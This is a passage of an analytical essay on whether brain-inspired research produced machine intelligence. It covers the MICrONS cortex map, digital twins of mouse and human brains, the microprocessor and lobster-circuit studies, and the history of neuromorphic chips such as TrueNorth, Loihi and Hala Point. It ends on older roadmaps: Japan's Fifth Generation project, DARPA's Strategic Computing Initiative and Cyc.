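The clearest finding about computation is the "like-to-like" rule, that excitatory neurons that respond to similar things connect more often than chance would predict. Researchers had already seen this in small samples, including one of 50 neurons and about 1,000 of their partners that Quanta described in 2016. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, showed that the rule also holds between layers and between visual areas, including for feedback connections. After accounting for how close the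 cells' branches came to each other, they found that what a neuron responds to predicted its connections better than where in the visual field it responds.

Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks with feedback on a simple classification task, and these developed the same like-to-like pattern of connections. Removing like-to-like connections harmed the networks' performance more than removing random ones. This suggests that the rule is useful to a brain, but engineers gain little by knowing it, because ordinary training already produces the pattern.

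| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Record and map a cubic millimetre of cortex | Met, for one mouse |
| Develop faster ways to map brains | Met; they helped other researchers map the whole brain of a fly |
| Find the rules by which cortical neurons connect | Partly met |
| Find out what the feedback connections do | Not met |
| Produce algorithms that learn from one example and transform machine learning | Not met |

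No algorithm derived from the map has come into general use in AI. The closest thing to one came from the recordings. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues, from Tolias's group, trained an image-recognition network to treat two pictures as similar when a mouse's neurons responded to them similarly. On small greyscale pictures, this made the network more accurate when images were noisy or had been altered to fool it. The developers of leading AI systems have not adopted the method. Those systems can now often recognize an unfamiliar object from one example, mainly because they were trained on far more data.

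Vogelstein had promised "the computational building blocks for the next generation of AI", but that generation was developed without them. The programme's supporters can fairly say that the data have been public for only a short time, and that much of the money went into tools nobody will have to invent again.

### A microprocessor under the electrodes

In MIT Technology Review's article on MICrONS, Eve Marder of Brandeis University called the work "heroic", and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania considered it among the most exciting things in neuroscience. Neither was part of the programme, and both had published experiments suggesting that such data might not be enough to explain a brain.

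In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out all its connections, so Jonas and Kording had a perfect connectome. They simulated the chip, which let them record all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

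Neuroscientists often find out what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. The transistors in this last group perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, which one game happens to require at a particular moment, so it would be a mistake to call one that is needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

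Other methods misled Jonas and Kording in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest point drawn on the screen, though none of them was designed to represent brightness. A statistical method condensed the activity of the whole chip into six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that controls whether it reads or writes memory. But they could recognize these matches only because they already knew about those signals. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions one by one and carries them out using a few stores for numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, which is what an engineer would say first about how it works.

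Jonas and Kording acknowledged the objection that a brain is not a microprocessor. The difference matters most for the lesion experiment. Every program on a 6502 reuses the same few circuits, whereas many brain areas are specialized, and neurologists have learned a great deal about language and sight by studying damage to them. A brain also usually survives the loss of a single neuron.

Critics can also say that the experiments were crude. A good experimenter would start with simpler programs than Donkey Kong, comparing one that only adds numbers with one that only moves them, much as vision researchers show animals simple bars and dots. The enthusiasts who reconstructed the chip did come to understand it, but it helped that they knew what an adder or a memory cell looks like, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for the cortex.

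These replies limit what the study shows about brains, but it still counts against the hope that complete data alone will explain a system. Von Neumann had complained in 1946 that neurologists' instruments would be too crude even for studying the ENIAC. Jonas and Kording had perfect instruments and a much smaller computer, and still could not explain how it worked.

### Half a million ways to make one rhythm

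Marder's experiment concerned a different problem, that many circuits can do the same thing. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder published it in 2004 as *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*. They studied the few neurons that make part of a lobster's stomach contract in a steady rhythm. These neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order.

The team modelled the circuit as three neurons joined by seven synapses. They made five versions of the pacemaker neuron, five of the second neuron and six of the third, each with different amounts of the various ion channels. They tried four of the synapses at five strengths each and the other three at six. Then they simulated every combination:

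5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 4 million of the circuits, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. When the team also required the timing to match recordings from real lobsters, 452,516 remained, or 2.2 per cent of all the circuits. Some of these produced almost identical rhythms even though their synapses and ion channels were very different.

A patch of cell membrane shows how this can happen. Suppose that it has two kinds of channel, one that pulls the voltage towards +50 millivolts with conductance *a* and one that pulls it towards −80 with conductance *b*. The voltage settles at

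*V* = (50*a* − 80*b*)/(*a* + *b*)

If the conductances *a* and *b* are 1 and 4 nanosiemens, the voltage is −54 millivolts. Doubling both conductances leaves the voltage unchanged, so nobody could tell the two membranes apart by measuring the voltage at rest.

However, an experimenter could tell the two membranes apart by disturbing them. A current of 50 picoamps would raise the first membrane's voltage by 10 millivolts and the second's by only 5. Disturbing real circuits can also reveal differences between them. When Marder's group later warmed the corresponding circuit in crabs, rhythms that had looked alike at normal temperatures broke down in different ways. Testing a circuit under many conditions therefore rules out many of the settings that fit a single recording.

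The settings still matter, since almost 98 per cent of the combinations failed. The ones that worked did so because their parts balanced one another, so averages from many animals may describe a circuit that doesn't work. MICrONS avoided some of this difficulty by getting the wiring and the activity from the same mouse, but it could not measure the ion channels and has data from only one mouse.

The result is more encouraging for an engineer. If half a million circuits can make the same rhythm, a machine can use any of them and doesn't have to copy the lobster's.

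### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

Recent projects have postponed the question of how the cortex works and tried to predict what it will do. A digital twin of a brain is a model fitted to recordings from that brain to predict its responses. Under the strict definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, a digital twin is a simulation, not an emulation, because its internal workings need not resemble the brain's.

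Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built the best-known example, for the mouse visual cortex. A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from a great deal of varied data and then needs only a little more training for each new use. Theirs is an artificial neural network with four parts:

1. One part uses a camera's record of the mouse's eye to work out how the screen looked from where the eye was pointing.
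2. Another takes the animal's running speed and the size of its pupil, which indicate how alert it is.
3. The core, by far the largest part, combines this information and extracts visual features from the video, with some memory of earlier frames.
4. The last part predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one place in the image.

The team trained the whole network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to new mice. This tests whether the core has learned something common to mouse brains.

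A neuron responds a little differently each time a mouse sees the same clip, so even a perfect model could not predict it exactly. The team therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, *r*, by an estimate of the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach:

score = *r*/*r*ₘₐₓ

The model's median score for four new mice watching new natural videos passed 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recordings from each mouse. A network trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The model also predicted responses to kinds of image absent from its training, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. It scored above 0.55 on the striped patches after 16 minutes of natural video, while the networks trained from scratch again needed more than an hour.

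This is strong evidence that the core captured something general. Still, the predictions are far from complete. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of the predictable variation that a model accounts for, and a score of 0.65 works out to about 42 per cent.

*AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) compares such a model to a flight simulator. The Allen Institute could slice the MICrONS mouse's brain only after the mouse had died, but researchers can still run new pictures through its model and relate the predicted responses to the wiring. Ding and colleagues did this to find out which aspects of a neuron's responses correlate with its connections.

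Researchers also use digital twins to search for images that no experimenter would have thought of. One such search found that some neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex divide their patch of the visual field into two parts. These neurons require a particular pattern in one part but respond to many variations of a texture in the other. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (February 2026) describes the search and how the team confirmed the finding in living mice. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (November 2026) used digital twins to screen more than a million images per neuron, but the researchers list as their main limitation that their conclusions rest on predicted responses, not direct experiments.

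### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to do something similar for the whole human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project will collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The investor Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, but Stanford has not said how much they are giving.

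Stanford plans to collect about 140 hours of data per person, which is an unusual amount. Meta's TRIBE v2, a model released earlier in 2026 that predicts brain responses to video, sound and text, was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans of 720 people, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*. That is roughly an hour and a half per person.

The team will scan each volunteer with two kinds of scanner. A very strong MRI machine locates changes in blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, but these changes lag well behind the neural activity that causes them. A wearable helmet measures the magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents millisecond by millisecond, but locates the currents poorly. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that on 11 November the team was still waiting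 for an ethics board's permission to recruit volunteers.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) divides the work into ten campaigns, each adding another area of mental life to the model. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers will test the model on conditions and datasets held out of its training, and use the results to plan the next experiments. They promise to make the data and models freely available. They list benefits for neuroscience and medicine, but do not mention better AI as a benefit.

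The boldest part of the plan is the institute's super-resolution hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model that must match both scanners' recordings and the volunteers' behaviour will reproduce brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can record, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

There is good reason to doubt this. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and a great many patterns of activity among them would look the same to a scanner outside the head. Any extra detail therefore has to come from assumptions built into the model, such as that a network trained to do the same tasks as a person will do them in a similar way. Those assumptions may be good, and researchers could test them by comparing the model's finer predictions with recordings from electrodes that surgeons already place in the brains of some people with epilepsy.

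Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, also wants the model to show where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. That is harder than predicting a person's brain activity during a film, for the same reason that resting voltage could not distinguish the two membranes. A model can match all of people's brain activity while they watch and listen and still be wrong about what happens when a doctor stimulates a brain.

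A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick raises a more general doubt. In The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Zhang argues that a true digital twin represents one particular person and keeps up with changes in that person's brain. On this view, what researchers can measure in a living brain limits how detailed a twin can be, however many neurons their computers can simulate. By that standard, Stanford's model will at first represent what about 100 brains have in common, and it could become a patient's twin only after further scans of that patient.

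### Prediction and explanation

Nine days after Stanford's announcement, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Patrick Mineault and Bing Brunton, whose group had joined the model of a worm's nervous system to the body of a fly. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Teams at Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and elsewhere are spending tens of millions of dollars on such models, and neuroscientists disagree about what the spending will achieve.

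Supporters say the models work because different samples of neurons from the same brain reveal much the same collective patterns of activity, and these patterns are similar across individuals. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* concludes that a network trained on many brains can learn what they share, and that scientists can then study the patterns it found. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva (2026) proposes treating AI models as laboratory animals. She grants that nobody designed these systems to explain the brain, but points out that researchers can alter them at will.

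Sceptics reply that models that predicted well used to provide explanations too, but no longer do. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, whose equations both predicted the shape of a spike and showed what causes it. A network with millions of adjustable numbers may predict just as well, but no one can follow its calculations in the same way.

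An experiment at York University in Canada supports part of this objection. Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and their colleagues used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of things such as bears, cars and faces, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other variations. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that AI vision models predicted the activity of neurons in primates fairly well, as earlier studies had found, but the neurons' activity could not be used to predict many of the models' internal features. Prediction between two real brains worked about equally well in both directions.

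The usual test does not detect this mismatch. Suppose a model has 100 features and 40 of them resemble something in the brain. If a weighted mixture of those 40 predicts every neuron, the other 60 do not affect the score. But the York team tested networks trained to recognize objects, whereas the mouse model was trained directly on neural activity, so it may have fewer features that are foreign to the brain. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* describes an early check of this, which compares real neurons with the parts of the mouse model that predict them.

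The microprocessor study shows that even an accurate model can be hard to explain. Jonas and Kording had a perfect digital twin of their chip, but they did not learn from it how the chip worked. They could record everything in it, disable any part and repeat any experiment, which are the advantages that supporters claim for models of the brain.

Still, the discovery about neurons with two-part visual fields is a real but limited explanation. It can be stated in a sentence, and experimenters have checked it in live animals. It describes what those neurons detect, which in Marr's terms belongs to the level of the problem, but not how the circuit detects it. The MICrONS map may help to explain that. The people who hoped to revolutionize machine learning most wanted to know how the cortex learns, and digital twins offer little help with that question. Researchers trained the mouse model with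 standard machine-learning methods, so even fully understanding how it works would not show how a mouse learns to see.

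## Did chips modelled on the brain lead to machine intelligence?

Engineers could build neuromorphic chips without a map like the one from MICrONS. These chips do some small jobs on very little power, but they have not led to machine intelligence. The leading AI systems run mostly on graphics processors, chips first developed for video games.

### Why spikes can save energy

A human brain runs on only about 20 watts, partly because it keeps memory and processing together. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. In an ordinary computer, numbers travel between separate memory and processor chips. By a common estimate for chips of around 2010, fetching a 32-bit number from a memory chip takes about 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding it to another takes 0.9.

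The other reason is that neurons send signals only when something happens. In an ordinary artificial neural network, every connection needs a multiplication and an addition each time, which together cost 4.6 picojoules by the figures in *Attacking the Spike* (2022). A spike is all or nothing, so there is nothing to multiply. If one arrives, the chip adds the weight, for 0.9 picojoules, and otherwise it does nothing. But one spike carries little information, so a spiking network usually has to run for several time steps. *Training a General Spiking Neural Network with Improved Efficiency and Minimum Latency* (2024) gives the count:

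additions = *s* × *T* × operations in the ordinary network

Here *s* is the average share of neurons that fire in each step, and *T* is the number of steps. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs:

| Network | Operations | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 multiplications with additions | 4,600 |
| Spiking, 10% active, 4 steps | 400 additions | 360 |
| Spiking, 50% active, 10 steps | 5,000 additions | 4,500 |

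The quiet network uses about a thirteenth of the energy, and the busy one saves almost nothing.

Even this count makes spikes look too efficient, because it leaves out the energy used to move data. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) includes it and, for typical neuromorphic hardware, recommends spikes only if the network needs at most five steps and fewer than about 5.7 per cent of its neurons fire in each. That is at most about 0.29 spikes per connection, whereas the simple count puts the break-even point at about 5. *Sustainable AI* (2025) reports a similar limit of 0.4 for one image-recognition network.

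Published energy savings can also depend on a weak baseline. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) argues that researchers often compare spiking networks with unoptimized ordinary ones. Engineers routinely shrink the numbers in an ordinary network from 32 bits to 8 or fewer, which saves a great deal of energy without any spikes.

### Mead's circuits and de Garis's artificial brain

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology founded the field in the 1980s and named it "neuromorphic". He noticed that when a transistor runs at a very low voltage, its current rises exponentially with the voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. A few transistors could therefore use their physics to compute what takes a digital chip many steps. With his student Misha Mahowald, he built a silicon retina that responded to edges and changes in light. In 1990 Mead estimated that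 the brain was a billion times as efficient as the digital computers of the day, and ten million times as efficient as the best he could imagine.

In 1993 Hugo de Garis, who worked at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, began a bolder project to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Such a brain would be too complex to design, so he proposed to evolve it. *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* describes how his networks grew on a grid of cells, each of which changed its state according to the states of its neighbours. Trails of cells served as nerve fibres. A sequence of instructions controlled when the trails extended, turned or split, and a synapse formed where two trails collided. The computer tested how well each network did a job, then recombined and mutated the sequences that had produced the best ones.

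By the end of 1995, circuits evolved in a two-dimensional version could produce a sine wave, and a simple artificial retina could measure the velocity of a moving line. De Garis thought the breakthrough depended on faster hardware and was a few years away at most.

*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, describes the hardware de Garis got, a machine that evolved a module of about 1,000 neurons in about a second. But a project statement quoted on Slashdot six and a half years into the project gave the maximum as 75 million neurons in 64,000 modules. In a 2002 message that Broderick reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, de Garis wrote that the project had "died". It had produced four machines but no artificial brain.

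At one module a second, the machine could have evolved all 64,000 in 18 hours. The main obstacle was the design work, because people had to decide what each module should do, devise a test for it and work out how to connect it to the others. At ten modules a day, that would have taken one person more than 17 years.

### SyNAPSE and the cat

In April 2008 DARPA, the former ARPA, invited proposals for a programme called SyNAPSE. *SyNAPSE* (Modha, 2008) reproduced the agency's argument that programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex, real-world environments. DARPA also thought such environments demanded an intelligence nobody had captured in an algorithm. It wanted electronics that would learn about their surroundings by themselves, and ultimately a machine with 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Modha led IBM's team, which competed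 with teams at Hewlett-Packard and HRL Laboratories.

IBM began with simulations on supercomputers. In November 2009 its team announced one that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports that the simulation had 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses. It ran on a machine with 147,456 processors, at 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

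Markram, whose own project had started in partnership with IBM, sent the company's chief technology officer an angry letter and copied it to reporters. His technical objection, reported in the Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), was that IBM had simulated "point neurons" with no branches, no detailed ion channels and "totally trivial synapses".

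Markram was right that the simulation was nothing like a cat's brain, but Modha had said so too. Modha (2009), *Archives for 2009*, states that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale". The accusation of fraud was therefore unfair, though naming the simulation after a cat was likely to cause some confusion. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his book, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung writes that Markram's Blue Brain had more realistic neurons but also lacked a well-defined way to judge whether it was succeeding.

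Modha's team also predicted that a nearly real-time simulation at human scale might be possible in 2019, on a computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second. The first officially ranked computer of that speed appeared in 2022. Simulations reached human scale sooner, but ran much more slowly. In *10^14*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported a simulation of 530 billion very simple neurons and 137 trillion synapses that ran 1,542 times slower than real time. They said it was not a realistic model of a human brain. Their supercomputer used about 8 megawatts. Running the network in real time on such machines would have taken about 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors, which helps explain why IBM wanted a special chip.

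### TrueNorth

That chip, TrueNorth, appeared in August 2014. According to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*, it had 5.4 billion transistors arranged in 4,096 cores, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses. It met DARPA's target for a single chip and used about 70 milliwatts.

In its main demonstration, TrueNorth picked out pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks in live video. According to a news report reposted by Portside, this took 63 milliwatts, and the chip used 176,000 times less energy than an ordinary processor running the same network. That is an achievement, but the comparison is unfair because the ordinary processor had to imitate a network designed for TrueNorth, which nobody would choose as a way to find cars with an ordinary processor.

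Reaching DARPA's target of 10¹⁴ synapses would have taken about 390,000 of these chips. Together they would have used 27 kilowatts, which is far less than 12 gigawatts but more than a thousand times what a brain uses.

TrueNorth also could not learn. Its engineers worked out the connection strengths on ordinary computers and loaded them onto the chip. In 2016 the IBM team trained image-recognition networks this way using backpropagation, a human-written algorithm of the kind the programme had set out to replace. TrueNorth then ran the networks almost as accurately as the best systems of the time, on less than a third of a watt.

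IBM's next design, NorthPole, which Modha's team presented in 2023, no longer used spikes. The chip keeps memory beside the processing units but does ordinary low-precision arithmetic. On a standard image-recognition test, it processed about 25 times as many pictures per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable technology. Its main drawback is that the whole network has to fit into the memory on the chips. In 2025 IBM described a 30-kilowatt rack of 288 NorthPole cards for running language models with 8 billion parameters. A single graphics card can hold a model of that size, though it would respond more slowly.

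### SpiNNaker, Loihi and Hala Point

SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, is made of a million small processors of the kind found in mobile phones. It was built for neuroscience, to simulate up to a billion simple neurons in real time, but researchers have mostly used it for much smaller networks. In 2019 a Manchester team ran a model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, in real time. A supercomputer had taken three times as long and used about ten times the energy, but a graphics processor used about the same energy as SpiNNaker. Within two years a single ordinary server ran the same model faster than real time.

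BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons but run about 10,000 times faster, so a year of simulated experience would take under an hour. But its networks are small, with at most 512 neurons on each chip. The Human Brain Project paid for software that opened BrainScaleS and SpiNNaker to outside researchers. Pipa and colleagues report that interest in the two machines then shifted from brain science towards AI. They also report that most of the project's early AI work used graphics processors, because it was unclear whether neuromorphic machines could handle mainstream AI. A company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker's successor.

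Intel's Loihi chip, from 2017, can adjust its synapses while it runs. In one experiment it learned to recognize ten smells from sensor readings after a single example of each. In 2021 Mike Davies and his colleagues at Intel reviewed the results from Loihi and found that it solved certain optimization and search problems with orders of magnitude less time and energy than ordinary processors, but that conventional deep networks gained little or nothing from running on it.

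In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which packs 1,152 second-generation Loihi chips into a box the size of a microwave oven. Intel said it could perform 20 quadrillion operations a second and exceed 15 trillion operations per joule on conventional deep networks, rivalling or beating graphics processors. According to the small print, engineers tested it by feeding random noise into a network from which they had removed nine in ten connections, and in which only a tenth of the neurons were active, leaving about one operation in a hundred to perform. Intel also says that Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses a second, about a fiftieth of the 20 quadrillion operations, so the larger figure seems to include operations the machine skipped. Nvidia's H100, a leading graphics processor of the time, performs nearly 3 trillion operations per joule without skipping any.

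| | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Neurons per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W | 14 million |
| SpiNNaker | Up to 1 billion | About 1 trillion | Up to 100 kW | 10,000 |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2.6 kW | 440,000 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 4 billion |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the artificial neurons differ in complexity and those in Hala Point can run 20 times faster than biological ones.

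### Why AI runs on graphics processors

Backpropagation needs small changes in a weight to cause small changes in the error. If a spiking neuron fires when its total input reaches 1, and the total is now 0.8, raising one weight by 0.01 leaves the neuron silent and the error unchanged, so the method calculates that the weight has no effect. Most units in ordinary networks respond gradually, so small changes in their weights do change the error. Researchers can work around the problem by treating each spike as a smooth curve during training. But they usually have to store what every neuron did at every time step, so training takes several times as much memory and computing.

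Training also suits graphics processors because nearly every connection is used for every example, so the hundreds of examples processed at once can share each weight the processor fetches. Fetching a weight takes 640 picojoules, or only 2.5 per example if 256 examples share it. Sparse spikes reduce this sharing because each example makes different neurons fire. A robot or a hearing aid has to process each input as it arrives, so it can't share fetches across a large batch, which helps explain why neuromorphic chips do best on small devices.

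Digital chips also improved far more than Mead expected. His estimates imply that the best imaginable digital machine would perform about a billion operations per joule. Nvidia's RTX 5090 performs about 170 billion. Supporters of neuromorphic chips can fairly object that graphics processors had a huge market to pay for this progress and their own chips did not, but it still kept raising the standard that a new kind of chip had to beat.

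### The best recent results

Engineers have begun to run language models on neuromorphic hardware. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest version of Llama 3.1. In preliminary tests, it produced text up to three times as fast as a conventional language model running on a small graphics processor and used half the energy.

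The Chinese SpikingBrain models are much larger, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) reports that the smaller one began answering a prompt of 4 million text fragments more than 100 times sooner than a conventional model would. That speedup comes mainly from a method of relating distant parts of a text that needs less computation, not from spikes. The spikes account for a claimed 40-fold energy saving, but this is theoretical, like the count above, and the models ran on graphics processors. Their developers converted them from existing language models that others had trained in the usual way.

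Small devices are more promising. *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (Neuroscience News, November 2026) describes a spiking design that classifies emotions from electrical recordings of the scalp in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard models. The energy saving would be useful in a headset, though the speed hardly matters because emotions change more slowly. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports that a new Peking University chip, which calculates inside its memory, models brain structures up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a processor from 2020. This could help neuroscientists and doctors, but the speed was not measured on an AI task.

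Some engineers think the chips have fallen short because they are not enough like brains. Yoo, El-Srouji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, write that TrueNorth, NorthPole, Loihi and SpiNNaker all failed to match the brain's scale, efficiency and ability to learn. They propose new machines that use light for long connections and moving ions for synapses. Better materials could well provide more connections for less energy. But the first gap they list is that nobody understands how networks of neurons learn, and new materials alone will not explain this.

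The brain's energy advantage is also now largest in learning. Producing ten fragments of text a second with Llama 3.1 would take about 60 watts, only about three times what a brain uses, on fully busy hardware as efficient as the RTX 5090. Training the model took Meta about 31 million processor-hours on processors drawing up to 700 watts each, or roughly 22 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly 1/6,000 as much. Nobody has yet trained a leading AI model on a neuromorphic machine.

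## How did roadmaps that did not copy the brain fare?

Roadmaps that did not copy the brain have missed their target dates about as badly as those that did. In the 1980s governments and companies paid for three large attempts to build intelligent machines out of logic and hand-written knowledge, and none reached its main goal. The research roadmaps of the past fifteen years put more weight on learning and mostly avoid dates. Large language models have since achieved a good part of these roadmaps' goals, although their developers did not follow the roadmaps.

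### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations were made from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. Kazuhiro Fuchi led the research at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo, with young engineers on loan from the big electronics companies. The planners wanted computers that could converse, understand speech and pictures, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The computers were to get 90 per cent of the translation right and leave the rest to people.

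Fuchi's team expected these abilities to follow from very fast logical inference. They used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out the consequences. Suppose that it has two facts and a rule:

- Hana is a parent of Ken.
- Ken is a parent of Mai.
- *X* is a grandparent of *Z* if *X* is a parent of *Y* and *Y* is a parent of *Z*.

To find Mai's grandparent, the computer matches the question to the rule with *Z* = Mai. It then has to find a parent of Mai and a parent of that person. The second fact gives *Y* = Ken, and the first then gives *X* = Hana. Each match counts as one inference, so this answer takes three. Computers of the early 1980s made at most about 100,000 inferences a second. ICOT aimed for 100 million to a billion by having hundreds of processors work on different parts of a problem at once.

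The hardware came close to plan. By 1992 ICOT's largest machines, with 256 and 512 processors, could make over 100 million inferences a second, and its theorem prover had settled some open questions in algebra. But ICOT had not built a system that could converse or translate as the planners had hoped. *The New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the project was ending without the technology Japan's computer industry wanted. The government, which had spent more than $400 million, offered the software free to anyone.

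Speed helped less than Fuchi's team had expected. If ten rules match at every step, the number of possible paths grows tenfold each time, so a computer 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Faster inference also could not supply the rules, and nobody knew how to write down everything a translator knows. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations improved so quickly that special machines for logic had no market. The ministry's next big programme, Real World Computing, included research on neural networks.

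### Strategic Computing

The United States responded to Japan with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA published the plan in October 1983 and expected to spend $600 million in the first five years. By 1993, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, it had spent about $1 billion.

DARPA drew the plan as a pyramid. New chips and parallel computers formed the bottom layer. These would support general abilities such as vision, speech recognition and expert reasoning, which would support three military applications: a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help navy commanders manage a battle. DARPA's managers thought that work on the applications would show researchers what the lower layers had to deliver.

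Much of the reasoning was supposed to come from expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. The pilot's assistant, for example, might have a rule that if oil pressure is falling and the engine is overheating, the pilot should reduce power. The program finds a rule whose conditions hold, adds its conclusion to the list of known facts, and looks again, since the new fact may trigger another rule. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA's estimates were guesses, because nobody had driven a vehicle this way.

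Martin Marietta built the vehicle near Denver. By 1987 it could follow a road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, and in one test it crossed 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 kilometres an hour. Shadows and changing light confused its vision software, and DARPA soon stopped the demonstrations. The pilot's assistant ran in simulators. The navy got a useful expert system at its Pacific headquarters, which helped staff plan how to rearrange the fleet when a ship was out of action.

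The by-products were better than the applications. DARPA's money helped create a market for parallel computers. At Carnegie Mellon University it supported Sphinx, which recognized continuous speech from people it had never heard, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Sphinx relied on statistics learned from recordings rather than rules from experts. Researchers at the same university also trained a small neural network to steer a van from camera images. DARPA officials later said that logistics software the army used in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. That claim is hard to check, and Strategic Computing was only one of the sources of that software.

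### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. He often pointed out that a medical program, given the details of a rusty car, might diagnose measles. In 1984 he began to supply the missing knowledge by hand at MCC, a Texas consortium that American computer companies had set up partly in response to the Japanese project.

Lenat's staff tried to write down what encyclopedia writers assume every reader already knows. Lenat planned to spend about ten years on this, after which the system, called Cyc, would know enough to learn mostly by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

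One of Lenat's examples was a search for pictures of happy people. A caption says that a man is watching his daughter take her first steps, and does not mention happiness. Cyc could find the picture by combining a few statements:

1. Taking one's first steps is an achievement.
2. If *x* is a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*.
3. If *x* loves *y*, and *x* sees *y* achieve something, then *x* is happy.

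Most such rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default. It also keeps statements in separate contexts, so it can store both that Dracula is a vampire and that there are no vampires.

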